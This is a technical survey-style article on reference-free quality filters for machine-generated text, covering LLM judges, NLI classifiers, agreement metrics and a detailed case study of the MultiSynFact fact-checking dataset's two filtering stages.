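# Reference-free filters for machine-generated text: language-model judges and multilingual inference models as quality gates

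## What a reference-free filter is

A reference-free filter is an automatic rule that keeps or discards a machine-generated text without comparing it with a correct answer written by a person. Developers apply such filters mainly to synthetic data, meaning examples that a language model writes in bulk for training or testing other models. The filter is usually also a model, such as a large language model prompted to grade the text or a smaller classifier that decides whether one text follows from another.

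### One claim and its source

*Beyond Translation* (Chung, Cobo and Serna, 2025) presents MultiSynFact, a collection of 2.2 million machine-written claims, which are short statements that a reader can check against evidence. In one example, Wikipedia states that "the Elves or Quendi are a sundered (divided) people" in J. R. R. Tolkien's fiction, and a language model turned that sentence into the claim that the Quendi, as Tolkien described them, are a divided people.

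The older way to judge whether the claim is good requires a *reference*, an output that a person wrote or checked and that therefore counts as correct. A reference-based metric measures how closely the generated text resembles the reference. BLEU, long a standard metric in machine translation, counts the word sequences that the two share. To use such a metric on the Quendi claim, somebody would have to read the Wikipedia sentence and write a good claim by hand. One reference would hardly be enough, because "Tolkien's Elves split into separate groups" would be just as good and has almost no words in common with the model's version. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025), a survey of the alternatives, lists among the problems with references that many different outputs can be correct and that references are costly to produce.

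Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) advised the annotators of *FEVER*, a fact-checking dataset made by hand, to spend no more than two or three minutes labelling a claim. At two minutes each, labelling 2.2 million claims would take about 73,000 hours, or roughly forty years of full-time work for one person. Writing a reference for each claim would probably take longer. Anyone who had 2.2 million human-written claims would also have little use for the generated ones.

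The developer does have the *source*, the text from which the model generated the item. The Wikipedia sentence is a source and not a reference, because it limits what a claim may assert but a good claim need not resemble it. A reference-free filter therefore compares the claim with its source or checks the claim's wording alone. The claim "They are a divided people" agrees with its source but is useless by itself, because readers can't tell who "they" are. A claim that readers can understand without the surrounding text is *self-contained*.

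### Faithful and true are different things

A text is *faithful* if it asserts only what its source supports, and *factual* if its claims are true. It can have either property without the other.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The journalist's summary and a language model's summary both placed the election in 2016. That date is correct but appears nowhere in the article, so the detail is true but unfaithful. A claim can also be faithful but false if its source is wrong. Thorne and colleagues use "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" as an example of a false claim (Kauai is in Hawaii). If a web page contained that sentence and a model turned it into a claim, the claim would be faithful to the page, and a filter that checked it only against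 the page should let it through.

A faithfulness check can discard true statements, and how often it does so depends on the generator. Maynez and colleagues had trained annotators mark unsupported passages in summaries of 500 news articles. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained such passages, and over 90% of the additions from outside the article were also wrong, so a faithfulness check would have removed mostly errors. The summarisers were weak by current standards, though, and a generator with more accurate background knowledge would lose more true statements to the same check. Researchers disagree about whether unsupported but true additions are faults at all. Maynez and colleagues accept them where they improve the summary.

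### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one text, the *premise*, relates to another, the *hypothesis*. The premise *entails* the hypothesis if a reader who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis. It *contradicts* the hypothesis if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise the relation is *neutral*. An NLI model is a classifier that assigns one of these labels to a pair of texts. When used as a filter, it takes the source as the premise and the generated claim as the hypothesis.

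Fact-checkers call the same relations *supports*, *refutes* and *not-info*. The Wikipedia sentence about the Quendi supports the claim that they are divided. It refutes the generated claim that the Elves are "not sundered but united by common ancestry". It has no bearing on whether their division ran deeper than that of other fictional peoples, so that claim gets not-info. A fact-checking dataset needs all three kinds of claim, so its filter has to keep a contradicted claim when the generator was told to write one.

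The two sets of labels correspond closely but not exactly. The fact-checking labels come from FEVER, whose annotators were to choose "not enough info" only when nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim, whereas an NLI label depends only on the given premise. The claim about other fictional peoples is therefore neutral towards its source sentence even if another page settles it. Some labels also depend on convention. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to choose "not enough info" for "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence describes her as a Colombian singer, since a person can hold two citizenships. Many readers would say that the evidence refutes the claim, and a filter that labelled such cases as refuted would discard claims that followed those guidelines.

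### What stands in for the reference

Ito and colleagues sort reference-free metrics by the proxy for quality that each one uses. Some are regression models trained on human ratings to predict the rating a new text would get. These work well where ratings are plentiful, as in machine translation. Many others measure correspondence between source and output. They may use NLI, or put the same question to both texts and compare the answers. A cruder method checks whether the same names and keywords occur in both, but it misses the change in meaning when a "not" is added. Correspondence metrics can find invented content but are poor at detecting clumsy or repetitive prose, so developers often pair them with a check on the wording alone, such as the sentence's probability under a language model. The remaining metrics use one text generator to grade another, with the risk that the two share errors.

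The *LLM judge*, which belongs to this last group, is a large language model prompted to score or label a text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the method and described its basic forms. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one text. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two texts or declares a tie. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, which makes comparison impractical for millions of items, while single scores tend to shift when the judge model changes. A judge can also return a label, such as "supported by the source", and many newer prompts ask for separate scores on several qualities. Scores and labels suit a filter because each item has to pass or fail by itself.

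Zheng and colleagues also tried giving the judge a reference solution. They gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with two answers shown in both orders. It accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. The sample is tiny and the model is now very old, but the same difficulty applies to any judge without a reference, which has to work out the right answer itself.

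### From a score to a gate

A score becomes a *gate* when it is combined with a rule about what passes, either a threshold or a required label. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turned web documents into more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers, used a small judge model (3.8 billion parameters) to grade the pairs from 1 to 5, and kept those that scored 4 or 5. The same judge with a threshold of 5 would be a different gate and produce a different dataset.

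Most of the evidence about automatic metrics concerns ranking systems rather than filtering individual items. To compare two translation programs, a researcher can average the scores of a thousand translations from each, and many of the errors on individual translations cancel out. They don't cancel out in a filter, because it accepts or rejects each item separately. Each mistake either leaves a bad item in the dataset or discards a good one.

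At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that LLM judges were the best at telling which translation system was better. On individual segments, however, older metrics with access to a reference beat them, which surprised the organisers. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) found a similar pattern in LLM judges of mathematical answers. They ranked models consistently, but even an accuracy above 80% left up to one verdict in five wrong. The judges were seldom wrong when they declared both of two answers correct, which is encouraging for filtering.

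A good ranking can also hide a bias. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human votes on nine systems, and the quality of every judge's ranking was consistent with random errors. But nine systems were too few for the ranking to show whether the errors were random. This matters for a dataset because systematic errors remove a particular kind of item instead of thinning out the whole set, as random errors do.

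### Counting a gate's mistakes

Suppose that a gate processes 1,000 generated claims and that a person then checks all of them. The figures are invented.

| | Person: good | Person: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate passes | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Gate discards | 170 | 130 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The *yield* is the share of claims that pass, here 700 of 1,000, or 70%. *Precision*, or purity, is the share of passed claims that are good, here 630 of 700, or 90%. *Recall* is the share of good claims that pass, here 630 of 800, or 79%. This gate raises purity from 80% to 90% but rejects 170 good claims.

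Gate and person agree on 760 claims, which sounds respectable until one considers a gate that passes everything. It would agree with the person on 800. *Chance-corrected agreement* removes this illusion by subtracting the agreement that the label frequencies alone would produce. In the most common version, Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement in the table is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so κ = (0.76 − 0.62) / 0.38, or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement, and the gate that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

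Human annotators do not agree perfectly either. Five annotators labelled each of 7,506 FEVER claims, and their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.68. This is a rough guide to how much agreement to expect from a machine on the same task.

Many papers instead report the correlation between a judge's scores and human scores, which can be misleading when the judge is used as a gate. A judge that scores every text one point too low correlates perfectly with the human raters, but with a threshold of 4 it rejects every text that they gave a 4. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 correlated strongly with human raters, but only 27 also passed a test comparing their kappa with the kappa between human raters.

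### From word overlap to judges

BLEU, which dates from 2002, and ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, which followed soon after, both need references. Translation researchers were already working on ways to evaluate translations without them. The bibliography of *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024) lists a 2004 paper on confidence estimation for machine translation and a 2009 paper on estimating the quality of single sentences. The field came to call this *quality estimation*. It was meant for practical situations, such as when a company has just translated a manual and has no reference translation of it.

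The problem also arose in summarisation, where by 2020 neural models wrote fluently and scored well on ROUGE but invented facts. Maynez and colleagues found that the degree to which an article entailed its summary tracked human judgements of faithfulness better than ROUGE did. *TRUE* (2022) tested a range of consistency metrics on 11 datasets with human labels and found that large NLI models were among the strongest, along with methods that generate and answer questions. It also criticised earlier comparisons for evaluating whole systems, which left accuracy on single examples unclear.

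LLM judges spread quickly from 2023, after Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of their use across languages, calls them the dominant way to evaluate many kinds of generated text, though mostly in English.

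Filtering was at first a minor use of evaluation methods and is now a standard one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a usual process in which developers remove near-duplicates, incoherent text and formatting errors from synthetic data, then use a judge or similar scoring model to select from what remains. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, warn that relying heavily on language models for scoring and filtering introduces those models' biases. In a typical use of filtering, *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) generated 31,777 question-answer pairs from German statutes and gave each pair to a reviewer model with only the text of the statute. The reviewer kept 23,905 pairs (75%).

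Translation researchers have started to test quality gates directly on the decision to accept or reject a translation. In 2026 WMT added a task in which systems must say whether a translation is free of errors, without access to references, and the organisers listed filtering data for language-model training among its uses. Their main measure, like kappa, gives no credit for labelling everything the same way. Testing this decision directly matters because a metric can do well in ordinary evaluations and still have weaknesses that show up in filtering. Ito and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison of filters for translation data in which COMET-QE, a widely used quality-estimation model, was good at detecting scrambled word order but poor at detecting when a number in the translation differed from the number in the source.

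## A worked case: two filters on 3.8 million generated claims

MultiSynFact, the collection that contains the Quendi claims, went through two gates. An LLM judge checked every claim, and an NLI model then checked those the judge accepted. Chung and colleagues published the prompts, the rules and the number of claims before and after the second gate, so readers can infer much about what each gate did. They posted the paper as a preprint in February 2025, and there seems to be no later version.

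### From a Wikipedia page to a claim

The pipeline takes eight sentences from each Wikipedia page: five random sentences from the page, plus the first, the last and a random sentence from its summary. Chung and colleagues sampled 30,000 pages, which gives 240,000 sentences. They accept that some are incomplete or hard to understand out of context, because real claims are often ambiguous too. Only the claims are synthetic, although *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rival resource, wrongly describes MultiSynFact's evidence as machine-written as well.

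Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small open model, then receives one sentence, the title of the page it comes from, and a request for a claim with a particular label. Each label has its own prompt, which has a slot for the language (English, Spanish or German) and asks for a self-contained claim of fewer than 30 words.

The prompts also ask for comparisons, with words such as "larger" or "faster". Chung and colleagues took this idea from *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021), whose dataset, VitaminC, pairs the same claim with two nearly identical pieces of evidence. Only one of them supports the claim, so a model has to be sensitive to small differences. But many Wikipedia sentences contain nothing to compare. The sentence about the Elves is one of them, and Mistral's not-info claim was that their division "may have been more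 profound" than that of other fictional peoples. Hardly any evidence could refute this claim, because it says "may".

A more serious problem is that the refutes prompt specifies a "falsified claim" but requires only that the sentence not support it, not that the two contradict each other. The claim "Tolkien's Elves are taller than his Dwarves" (an invented example) meets that condition, but its relation to the sentence is neutral. The not-info prompt's instructions specify a claim that the evidence cannot verify, but its output template, apparently copied from the refutes prompt, specifies a falsified one.

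### The first gate: the generator rates its own claim

Mistral returns the claim and six ratings of it in a single JSON reply. It gives scores from 1 to 5 for how self-contained the claim is, how well the sentence supports it, how objective it is and how good it is overall. It also assigns a category (C0, C1 or C2) and rates how factual the claim is, although the prompt's suggested answers for this last rating all amount to "real".

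A claim passes if it meets all of these conditions:

- its category matches the intended label (C1 for supports, C0 for refutes, C2 for not-info);
- its overall quality score is above 3;
- its self-containedness score is above 3.

The other three ratings do not affect whether a claim passes. A claim written as "supports" could pass with the lowest possible support score, as long as Mistral had put it in C1.

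The category is the part of the rule that checks faithfulness, and there are good reasons to distrust it. Mistral judges whether the claim is supported right after an instruction to write a supported claim, so the prompt practically supplies the answer. Models may also rate their own text too highly.

Mistral is also poor at this kind of labelling. Chung and colleagues gave it human-written claims from VitaminC with their evidence and asked only for a label. They scored it by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages the three scores with equal weight. Mistral scored 0.450 in English, 0.422 in Spanish and 0.389 in German, where random guessing would score about 0.3. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 0.759 in English. The pipeline used a different prompt from this test, but that prompt was longer and vaguer, so it seems unlikely to have made Mistral much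 better.

The prompt defines C0 as "not supported", while Chung and colleagues treat it as contradicted. The claim about tall Elves is not supported, so Mistral could correctly put it in C0, and the gate would then pass it as an example of refutation. Under the prompt's definition, a good not-info claim also belongs in C0, and the gate would discard it.

Chung and colleagues don't report how many claims this gate discarded, and readers can't reconstruct the number from the paper. One claim per label from each of 240,000 sentences would make 720,000 claims per language, but 1.52 million English claims passed the gate. Either the pipeline used each sentence several times or it drew on more sentences than the paper describes. If it reused sentences, many of the claims are probably close variants of one another.

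### The second gate: an NLI model

The second gate uses a much smaller model, a version of Microsoft's multilingual mDeBERTa that Moritz Laurer trained for NLI. The pipeline discards every claim whose NLI label does not match the intended one. Each surviving claim therefore has the same label from the prompt, Mistral's category and the NLI model.

The counts before and after this gate are complete. The percentages below are calculated from them, and the last two columns give the share of each language's claims that received each label.

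| | Before | After | Pass rate | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English supports | 469,582 | 264,460 | 56% | 31% | 30% |
| English refutes | 479,500 | 179,446 | 37% | 32% | 20% |
| English not-info | 572,612 | 451,317 | 79% | 38% | 50% |
| Spanish supports | 397,184 | 253,285 | 64% | 34% | 36% |
| Spanish refutes | 335,463 | 115,413 | 34% | 29% | 16% |
| Spanish not-info | 420,054 | 331,570 | 79% | 36% | 47% |
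| German supports | 357,069 | 214,651 | 60% | 31% | 32% |
| German refutes | 371,917 | 126,629 | 34% | 32% | 19% |
| German not-info | 439,919 | 338,754 | 77% | 38% | 50% |
| All claims | 3,843,300 | 2,275,525 | 59% | | |

The gate discarded nearly 1.6 million claims, almost half of them labelled refutes. The three labels were fairly evenly balanced before filtering, but about half of the remaining claims are not-info and fewer than one in five are refutes.

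Chung and colleagues attribute the skew to the difficulty of generating refuting claims. If so, the difficulty isn't visible in the number of refutes claims that Mistral produced and accepted. Before the NLI gate, they were about as common as supports claims, and slightly more common in English and German. The shortage appears only after the gate, where a second model disagrees with Mistral about what counts as a refutation.

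### Why so few refuting claims survive

Model error alone probably doesn't explain why the NLI model rejected so many refutes claims. Laurer (2022), in the model card *mDeBERTa-v3-base-xnli-multilingual-nli-2mil7*, reports an accuracy of 87% in English, 83% in Spanish and 82% in German on XNLI, a standard multilingual test. On English pairs adapted from FEVER, which are closer to MultiSynFact's claims, accuracy was 76%. If every English refutes claim really did contradict its source, the model mislabelled 63% of them, compared with 24% of the FEVER pairs. It could be unusually weak on contradictions or on Mistral's style, but it seems more likely that many of these claims were never contradictions, because the prompt asked only for claims the sentence doesn't support and the judge may have applied the same loose standard. The NLI gate was right to reject any such claims, which resulted from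 a fault in the prompts.

This can't explain all the discards, because the gate also discarded 44% of the English supports claims, and the supports prompt has no such ambiguity. Some of these claims no doubt added something the source lacks. Others may have failed because the two models had different information. Mistral received the page title, whereas the paper describes the NLI model's premise as the source sentences alone. In an invented example, a page about Marie Curie contains the sentence "She won the prize again in 1911", and Mistral writes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize again in 1911". Without the title, nobody can tell who "she" is or which prize she won, so neutral is a defensible label. The gate would then discard a good claim because Mistral had made it self-contained, as the prompt required.

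Missing context of this kind would lead the inference model to label both supports and refutes claims as neutral, but would not affect not-info claims. It would therefore account for the high pass rate of not-info claims, which the loose definition of refutes does not explain. Sentences picked at random from the middle of a page probably depend on context fairly often, so the effect could be large. Adding the page title to the premise would be an easy way to test this.

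A breakdown of the NLI model's labels for the discarded claims would also help narrow down the cause, but Chung and colleagues don't publish one. If most of the discarded refutes claims were labelled neutral, the likely cause is loose prompting or missing context. If many were labelled entailment, either Mistral failed to write false claims or the NLI model missed negations.

The pass rates also don't measure how well the gate works in each language. "Supports" claims passed more often in Spanish (64%) than in English (56%), although the NLI model is more accurate in English. A pass rate depends on the gate, the claims, and how many bad claims the first gate had already removed.

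### What the judge's scores missed

Chung and colleagues report Mistral's average scores for the claims on four qualities, for each combination of three languages and three labels, before and after the NLI gate. Removing the 1.6 million claims that the NLI model rejected changed none of the 36 reported averages. Self-containedness averages 5 and overall quality averages 4 for every language and label.

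This is partly an artefact, because the tables round to whole numbers, which can hide a difference of almost a point, and the first gate had already removed every claim that scored 3 or less on these two qualities. But the support score had no such threshold, and it doesn't change either. It averages 5 for supports and 1 for refutes. For not-info it averages 1 in Spanish and German and 2 in English, so it barely separates a contradicted claim from an unverifiable one. At this resolution, the judge's scores don't reflect whatever the NLI model was responding to, and a developer who looked only at them would have concluded that the second gate did nothing.

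Simple word overlap did change. The average ROUGE-L between claim and source, which measures the longest sequence of words that they share in the same order, rose from 0.46 to 0.50 for German supports claims. Since 60% of those claims passed, the average *d* for the discarded ones follows from

0.46 = 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × *d*,

which gives *d* = 0.40. The same calculation gives about 0.43 for English and 0.42 for Spanish. So the gate prefers supports claims that stay close to the wording of the source. Those may well be more faithful on average, since a claim that strays from the wording has more chances to stray from the meaning. The NLI model may also fail to recognise a good paraphrase. In that case the gate makes the dataset easier and more repetitive, because what remains is weighted towards claims that a reader could match to the source by their vocabulary.

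### Errors in the printed examples

The paper prints one source sentence in each language, with three claims for each sentence. It presents them as examples from the dataset, so they presumably passed both filters. There are too few to estimate an error rate, and the authors may well have picked good ones, but several contain mistakes that a native speaker would notice at once.

The Spanish source describes the Nevado del Huila, a mountain whose summit is the highest point of the three Colombian departments that share it. In the refutes claim, the summit is "la puntalina más baja" of the three. *Puntalina* is not a normal Spanish word for a point or a summit, and Mistral seems to have made it up. The paper's English translation is "the lowest point", which hides the error from readers who don't know Spanish. The supports claim also has a grammatical error, since it uses *es* for the mountain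 being divided between the departments, where the source correctly has *está*.

According to the German source, the colony of Berbice passed to Great Britain under a treaty of 1814. The supports claim has two stray characters in place of the "ß" in *Großbritannien* and uses the wrong preposition. The not-info claim compares the number of Dutch and British settlements but uses the word *Menge* (quantity or crowd), where a German would write *Anzahl* (number). It also contains the odd compound "Niederländisch-Berbice-Siedlungen", which may come from the title of the page, about the creole language Berbice Dutch.

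All six of these Spanish and German claims have the right label. For instance, the summit can't be both the highest and the lowest point, so that claim is a contradiction even with an invented noun in it. The NLI gate passed all six because it tests the relation between two texts, which bad grammar seldom changes. The only protection against bad Spanish was Mistral's score for overall quality, and a model that writes *puntalina* in a claim will probably accept the word when it grades the claim.

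### The human check

Chung and colleagues checked some of the claims by hand. For each version of a prompt, they drew ten random claims per label. Two of the authors checked the labels and rated the claims from 1 to 5 for overall quality, grammar and relation to the source. If the average for any of the three was 4 or lower, the team revised the prompt and tried again. They produced the final dataset after five rounds.

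This is a sensible way to develop a prompt, since ten claims are enough to expose a fault that affects half the output, but they are too few to measure the purity of a dataset. Even with a true error rate of 26%, all ten claims would have the right label one time in twenty. An average score above 4 can also include very bad claims. For example, eight perfect scores and two scores of 1 average 4.2. And because prompt development stopped at the first version that passed, the last sample is likely to be somewhat lucky.

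Chung and colleagues don't report the final ratings, how often the two raters agreed or how many labels were wrong. They also don't say whether the check used ten claims per language or ten across all three. The check provides no evidence about the discarded claims, so it can't show how many good ones the gates threw away.

Shen and colleagues ran a fuller audit of their resource, which links facts in Wikidata, a structured database, to passages in Wikipedia. Annotators checked 4,200 links and found 92.1% correct, with a 95% confidence interval from 91.3% to 92.9%. The sample was large enough to compare matching methods, whose accuracy ranged from 81% for the weakest to 97% for links between pages. Shen and colleagues also estimated that the pipeline had missed 24% of the links it should have found. These figures don't apply to MultiSynFact, where a language model writes the claims, but an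 audit of similar size would have added little to the cost of generating 3.8 million of them.

### Does the second gate improve a trained model?

The paper supports the NLI gate mainly with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. Chung and colleagues trained mDeBERTa to label claims, using VitaminC's training set and synthetic claims that had passed either the first gate alone or both gates. They tested it on VitaminC's test claims. The table also includes their result without synthetic data. All scores are macro F1.

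| Training data | English | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC alone | 0.851 | 0.819 | 0.814 |
| With claims that passed the first gate | 0.847 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
| With claims that passed both gates | 0.846 | 0.825 | 0.819 |

Chung and colleagues conclude that the NLI gate helps with multilingual data. The Spanish and German scores are consistent with that. Claims that had passed only the first gate gave almost no improvement in those languages, but adding the second gate produced a gain of about half a point on a 100-point scale. In English the second gate made no difference, and the model did best with no synthetic claims. Chung and colleagues suspect that mDeBERTa had already seen VitaminC during its original training.

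These differences are very small, and each score seems to come from a single training run. Training a model twice on the same data gives slightly different scores because training involves random choices. In *X-FACT* (2021), which introduced a fact-checking dataset in 25 languages, Gupta and Srikumar trained each model four times. The standard deviations were between 0.1 and 1.5 points in their main experiments and reached 4.5 points when they added English claims to the training data. Their training set was far smaller than VitaminC's, so the variation here is probably at the lower end of that range. Even so, the German difference of 0.4 points could be due to chance, while the Spanish difference of 0.7 points is somewhat more convincing.

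Even if the gain is real, its cause is unclear, because the second gate changed the size and label balance of the synthetic data as well as the quality of the claims. Training on a random sample of the unfiltered claims with the same size and label balance as the filtered set would isolate the effect of claim quality. The change in balance probably didn't help, which makes the small gains a little more impressive. It moved the training data away from the test set in Schuster and colleagues' dataset, where only 13% of the 55,197 pairs are labeled not-info and 37% are labeled refutes.

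Another complication is that the filter and the trained model are both mDeBERTa with further training. Laurer's version had been trained on FEVER, which also supplied the claims behind more than a third of VitaminC's test pairs. By selecting claims, the filter may pass on to the trained model some of what it learned from FEVER. That would be useful to a developer, but it would not mean that the filter had removed bad claims. The Spanish and German tests are also machine translations of the English one, so they show little about how the data would help with claims written by Spanish or German speakers.

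The relationship matters even more for the paper's highest scores. When Chung and colleagues trained and tested mDeBERTa on their own synthetic data, it reached a macro F1 of 0.946 in English and just over 0.93 in Spanish and German. These scores don't prove that the labels are clean, because the filter had removed every claim on which another mDeBERTa disagreed with the label, leaving only cases that are easy for such a model.

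MultiSynFact's largest reported benefit was on X-FACT, whose claims come from professional fact-checkers. With training in all the dataset's languages, adding the synthetic data raised the average for Spanish and German from 0.308 to 0.511. All of the gain came from Spanish, which rose from 0.261 to 0.666, while German stayed at 0.356. Chung and colleagues had to reduce X-FACT's seven labels to three, and they put "mostly false" under not-info. A German claim that Muslim prayers are compulsory in Catholic schools has that rating, so it became an example of missing evidence. X-FACT is also a weak test of whether a model uses evidence, because Gupta and Srikumar's model scored 38.9 with search results and 38.2 with only the claim. Chung and colleagues tried only the fully filtered data on X-FACT, so the second filter may have contributed nothing to the Spanish gain.

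## Natural language inference models as gates

The inference model that rejected nearly 1.6 million of Mistral's claims is very small by current standards. It has 279 million parameters, according to AIDAM, a fact-checking project that has adapted it, while Mistral has about 7 billion. Given a source and a claim, the inference model can only return three numbers, not text, and the gate turns those numbers into a decision.

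### From two texts to a decision

The model receives the premise and the hypothesis as one sequence, with a marker between them. A single neural network, the *encoder*, processes the whole sequence, so it can relate each word of the hypothesis to each word of the premise. A two-tower model instead converts each text separately into a list of numbers and then compares the lists. Drchal, Ullrich and colleagues (2023) built fact-checkers for Czech, Polish, Slovak and English in *Pipeline and Dataset Generation for Automated Fact-checking in Almost Any Language*. They explain that in document search, two-tower models are faster because they can process every document in advance, but processing both texts together tends to be more accurate.

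A final layer turns the encoder's output into three *logits*, one for each label. A logit can be any number, and the softmax function converts the three into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(label) = e^(that label's logit) / (sum of e^(logit) over the three labels).

Take the source "She won the prize again in 1911" and the claim "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize again in 1911", and suppose that the model produces these logits (the figures are invented):

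| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| e^logit | 7.39 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| Probability | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |

A gate that requires a label match, as MultiSynFact's did, checks only which label has the highest probability. Here that label is entailment, so the claim passes as "supports". A gate that requires an entailment probability of at least 0.8 rejects it. Conversely, if entailment had 0.45 and neutral 0.50, the claim would fail the label match but pass a threshold of 0.4. Label matching has no minimum confidence, and with three labels the top one may have barely more than a third of the probability.

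Thresholds are also problematic because the probabilities are often unrealistic. Drchal and colleagues found their classifiers extremely overconfident, with probabilities that often exceeded 99%. They corrected this with *temperature scaling*, which divides all three logits by one number fitted on labelled data. Dividing the logits above by 2 lowers the entailment probability from 0.705 to 0.547. With a threshold of 0.6, the claim would pass before the correction and fail afterwards, even though entailment remains the most probable label. A threshold that works for one model is therefore a poor guide to the right threshold for another.

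A developer needs some human-labelled items to choose a threshold sensibly. *TRUE*, a comparison of consistency metrics on 11 datasets, mainly reports the area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. When a dataset had a development set, *TRUE* also chose the threshold that maximised √(*t* × (1 − *f*)), where *t* is the share of inconsistent texts the metric catches and *f* is the share of consistent texts it wrongly flags.

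That formula leaves out the share of bad texts, which strongly affects purity. In *TRUE*, the share of consistent texts ranges from 10.2% in one set of summaries to 81.6% in another. A gate that passes 80% of good texts and 20% of bad ones would have a purity of 31% on the first set and 95% on the second.

### Answers without evidence

The training data for NLI models comes from crowd workers, who read a premise and write one hypothesis that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither. Workers fall into habits, and a model can learn those habits instead of the task.

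In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and Poliak and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), who built the multilingual test set XNLI, cite an accuracy of 53% from Gururangan's experiment, compared with about a third for guessing. One cue is negation. Conneau and colleagues found that a translation of "no", "not" or "never" was among the two strongest signs of contradiction in all 15 of their languages.

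This matters for a gate because the generator also writes claims to fit a requested label. Mistral's refuting claim about the Elves, "not sundered but united by common ancestry", contains the cue that the NLI model may have learned. The model's label could then match the requested one even if the source had no effect on it. The low pass rate of MultiSynFact's refutes claims suggests that the cue alone seldom determined the label. A developer could check by pairing each claim with an unrelated source and running the gate again. If the model still labels a claim as a contradiction, the label comes from the claim's wording.

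Another shortcut is word overlap. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, cite a 2019 experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which NLI models tended to predict entailment when the two texts shared many words. This shortcut fails on an example in *TRUE*. The source credits Tommy Lee as a record's producer and Michael Beinhorn as its drummer, while the paraphrase uses nearly all the same words but gets the meaning wrong by swapping the two men.

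The NLI Stress Tests, a set of English pairs by Naik and colleagues, measure how much such patterns lower a model's accuracy. Artetxe and colleagues ran them on XLM-R, a large multilingual encoder. It got about 90% of ordinary English pairs right, but only 67% on the word-overlap test and 61% on the negation test. Reliance on overlap would also help explain why MultiSynFact's gate favoured claims labelled "supports" that stayed close to the source's wording.

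### How the model learns other languages

Multilingual NLI models are trained in two stages. *Myanmar XNLI* (Htet and Dras, 2025), which introduces a Burmese test set, describes the first stage for mDeBERTa, the encoder behind MultiSynFact's gate. Microsoft trained mDeBERTa on web text in 100 languages, without paired translations, to detect which words in a passage had been replaced. This stage teaches the model a good deal about each language but nothing about the three NLI labels.

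The second stage needs labelled pairs, most of which are in English, so developers translate them. XNLI is the best-known example. Conneau and colleagues took 250 sentences from each of ten kinds of English text and had workers write three hypotheses for each sentence, which gave 7,500 pairs. Professionals then translated the premises and hypotheses into 14 languages, working on them separately so that the context of one wouldn't influence the translation of the other. The translated pairs keep the labels of the English originals.

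XNLI was meant for testing and is too small for training on its own. Laurer, in *multilingual-NLI-26lang-2mil7*, therefore machine-translated 105,000 English pairs into each of 26 languages, which took about 100 hours on one A100 GPU. Most of the pairs came in equal parts from four English datasets, one of them based on FEVER. According to the model card, *mDeBERTa-v3-base-xnli-multilingual-nli-2mil7*, the training set also included English pairs, XNLI's validation pairs, and some pairs that mix English with another language. Laurer left out Bulgarian, Greek and Thai at this stage to test whether the model's inference skill would carry over to them. It did; the model scored 82% in Bulgarian, the same as in German.

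A label copied from an English pair to its translation stays correct only if the translation preserves the relation between the two sentences. Conneau and colleagues had bilingual annotators relabel 100 pairs in English and another 100 in French. The annotators recovered the original label for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones, so the loss seemed negligible. In *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) repeated the exercise with 200 pairs per language. The new labels matched the originals for 90.5% of English pairs but only 66.5% of Hindi and 60% of Urdu ones. In one Urdu pair, "a pretty scary day" was translated as a beautiful day, so "It was a relaxing day" no longer contradicted it. Labels matched more often for Google's machine translations than for the professional ones, at 80% for Hindi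 and 71% for Urdu, which is somewhat reassuring for machine-translated training sets.

Other evidence suggests that translation quality is a constraint. *Natural Language Inference (NLI) datasets in Czech* warns that machine translation may have made some labels wrong. Htet and Dras found that correcting their Burmese translations improved accuracy about as much as their best other method or combination of methods.

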